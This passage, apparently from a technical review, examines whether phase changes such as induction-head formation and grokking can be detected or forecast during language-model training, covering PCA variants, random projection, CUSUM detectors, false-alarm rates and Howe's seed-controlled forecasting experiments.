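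Incremental PCA, which updates the components without going back to the old data, is useful mainly when the table of outputs is too large to store. *Online Principal Component Analysis in High Dimension* (Cardot and Degras, 2015) compares several such algorithms for accuracy, speed and memory. Many of them keep only a few components and discard the rest at each update. This makes turns harder to find, because a new skill starts as a small movement outside the main components, and the algorithm may discard it repeatedly before it becomes large enough to keep.

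Random projection also saves memory, by replacing a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations that roughly preserves distances. *Sequential Low-Rank Change Detection* (2016) found that a detector using enough of these combinations could detect a change with little loss of performance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied random projection to the parameter updates of a 51-million-parameter language model. With 100 numbers per update, a ratio between successive singular values was off by 7.4 per cent on average and 20 per cent at worst, which could be enough to hide a small turn.

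### Lead time in the published runs

In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the turn at step 7,000 came 1,500 steps before induction heads began to form, and the turn at step 17,700 came 700 steps after the end of the stage in which they formed. The later turn was too late to warn of induction, and there are several reasons not to treat the earlier one as a forecast.

Nobody could have seen this turn at step 7,000, because Hoogland and colleagues computed the axes from all 50,000 steps and smoothed each score using checkpoints before and after it. Their supporting evidence, the flat bottom of the form potential, lasted from step 6,500 to step 10,000. By the time a researcher had seen all of it, the induction heads would have been forming for 1,500 steps.

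The turn also doesn't show what will happen or when. In a run with five stages, any turn before the last stage is followed by another stage. The heads that attend to the previous token had started to develop at step 6,500, so the turn may have marked a change already under way. The evidence also comes from a single run, with no comparison runs in which induction failed to form. If the same turn appeared in such runs, it wouldn't help predict induction.

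### Live and prospective tests of other signals

Automatic monitoring of large training runs is usually simpler than any method described here. The system in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, detects breakdowns rather than new skills. It checks the loss over a sliding window of recent steps and restarts the run from a stable checkpoint if the loss stays too high. *Leap+Verify* (2026) is more similar to essential dynamics. It identifies phases of training in real time by running the model on a fixed set of inputs, but it compares the model's internal activations instead of its outputs.

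Two studies by Xu applied related methods to parameters. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* tracks the singular values of a sliding window of parameter updates. When the training data of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model changed at step 17,800, CUSUM detected the change at step 18,200, two checkpoints late. This was an easy case, since the learning-rate schedule changed at the same time and the validation loss had already dropped sharply at step 17,800. The signal appeared to follow the loss by one checkpoint when the window held 10 updates, but to lead it by two when the window held 30. The paper's definition labels each window by its first update. If Xu calculated the lags from those labels, the 30-update signal would not have been available until long after the loss had changed.

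In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) ran PCA on a growing record of parameters from models that grokked, meaning that they memorised their training examples and only much later learned to handle new ones. In one model that learned to track the nesting of brackets, the first component's share of the variance peaked at step 600, and the model generalised at step 2,900. In models that translated commands into sequences of actions, the share was still rising when they generalised, so its peak gave no advance warning.

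Another signal in that study, which measures how much the order of two training batches matters, rose before generalisation in both tasks. But *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that it also rises in runs that never generalise. It also takes a lot of compute, at 20 forward and backward passes per measurement.

False alarms are a recurring problem for signals that don't depend on a named skill. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied CUSUM and two similar methods to signals from models training without labels. Even the best combinations, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start, and they also raised alarms in some runs with no decline. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) found a signal that separated a failing run from a healthy one at epoch 2, eight epochs before accuracy did. But changing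 the batch size, a much milder change, moved the signal by a similar amount, and the paper had only one run for each type of failure.

The most convincing forecasts are in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A previous-token head, which induction relies on, formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would learn induction first. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

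Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step interval in which the event would occur. The prediction was correct in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs in a new artificial language. However, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay after the warning, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, in which induction emerges at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. This rule held in all five runs of a further test.

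As a control, Howe trained models that could not learn induction because their data contained no repetition. The warning still went off in all 10 models trained on a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Requiring an early improvement in behavior at the same time removed these false alarms.

These forecasts depend on knowing which skill to expect and what comes before it, whereas essential dynamics is meant to work without that knowledge. Howe also tested a signal that didn't require it, in a separate set of grokking experiments. The signal initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in new runs it triggered in models that could not generalise. It turned out to detect mainly the experimenter's changes to training.

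Forecasts from outputs are doubtful for another reason. In the 30 transformers, the gradual improvement in copying before induction emerged was almost uncorrelated with when induction emerged (rank correlation −0.03). Copying was only one measure of behavior, though, and a path through thousands of outputs could contain more information.

Howe's design would be a good way to test this. A researcher could use some of the runs to fix the axes and the alarm threshold, then measure in the others how long before or after induction the alarm goes off. They could measure the false-alarm rate on models that cannot learn induction. Howe did all the training on a single consumer graphics card, so the experiment would need little compute.
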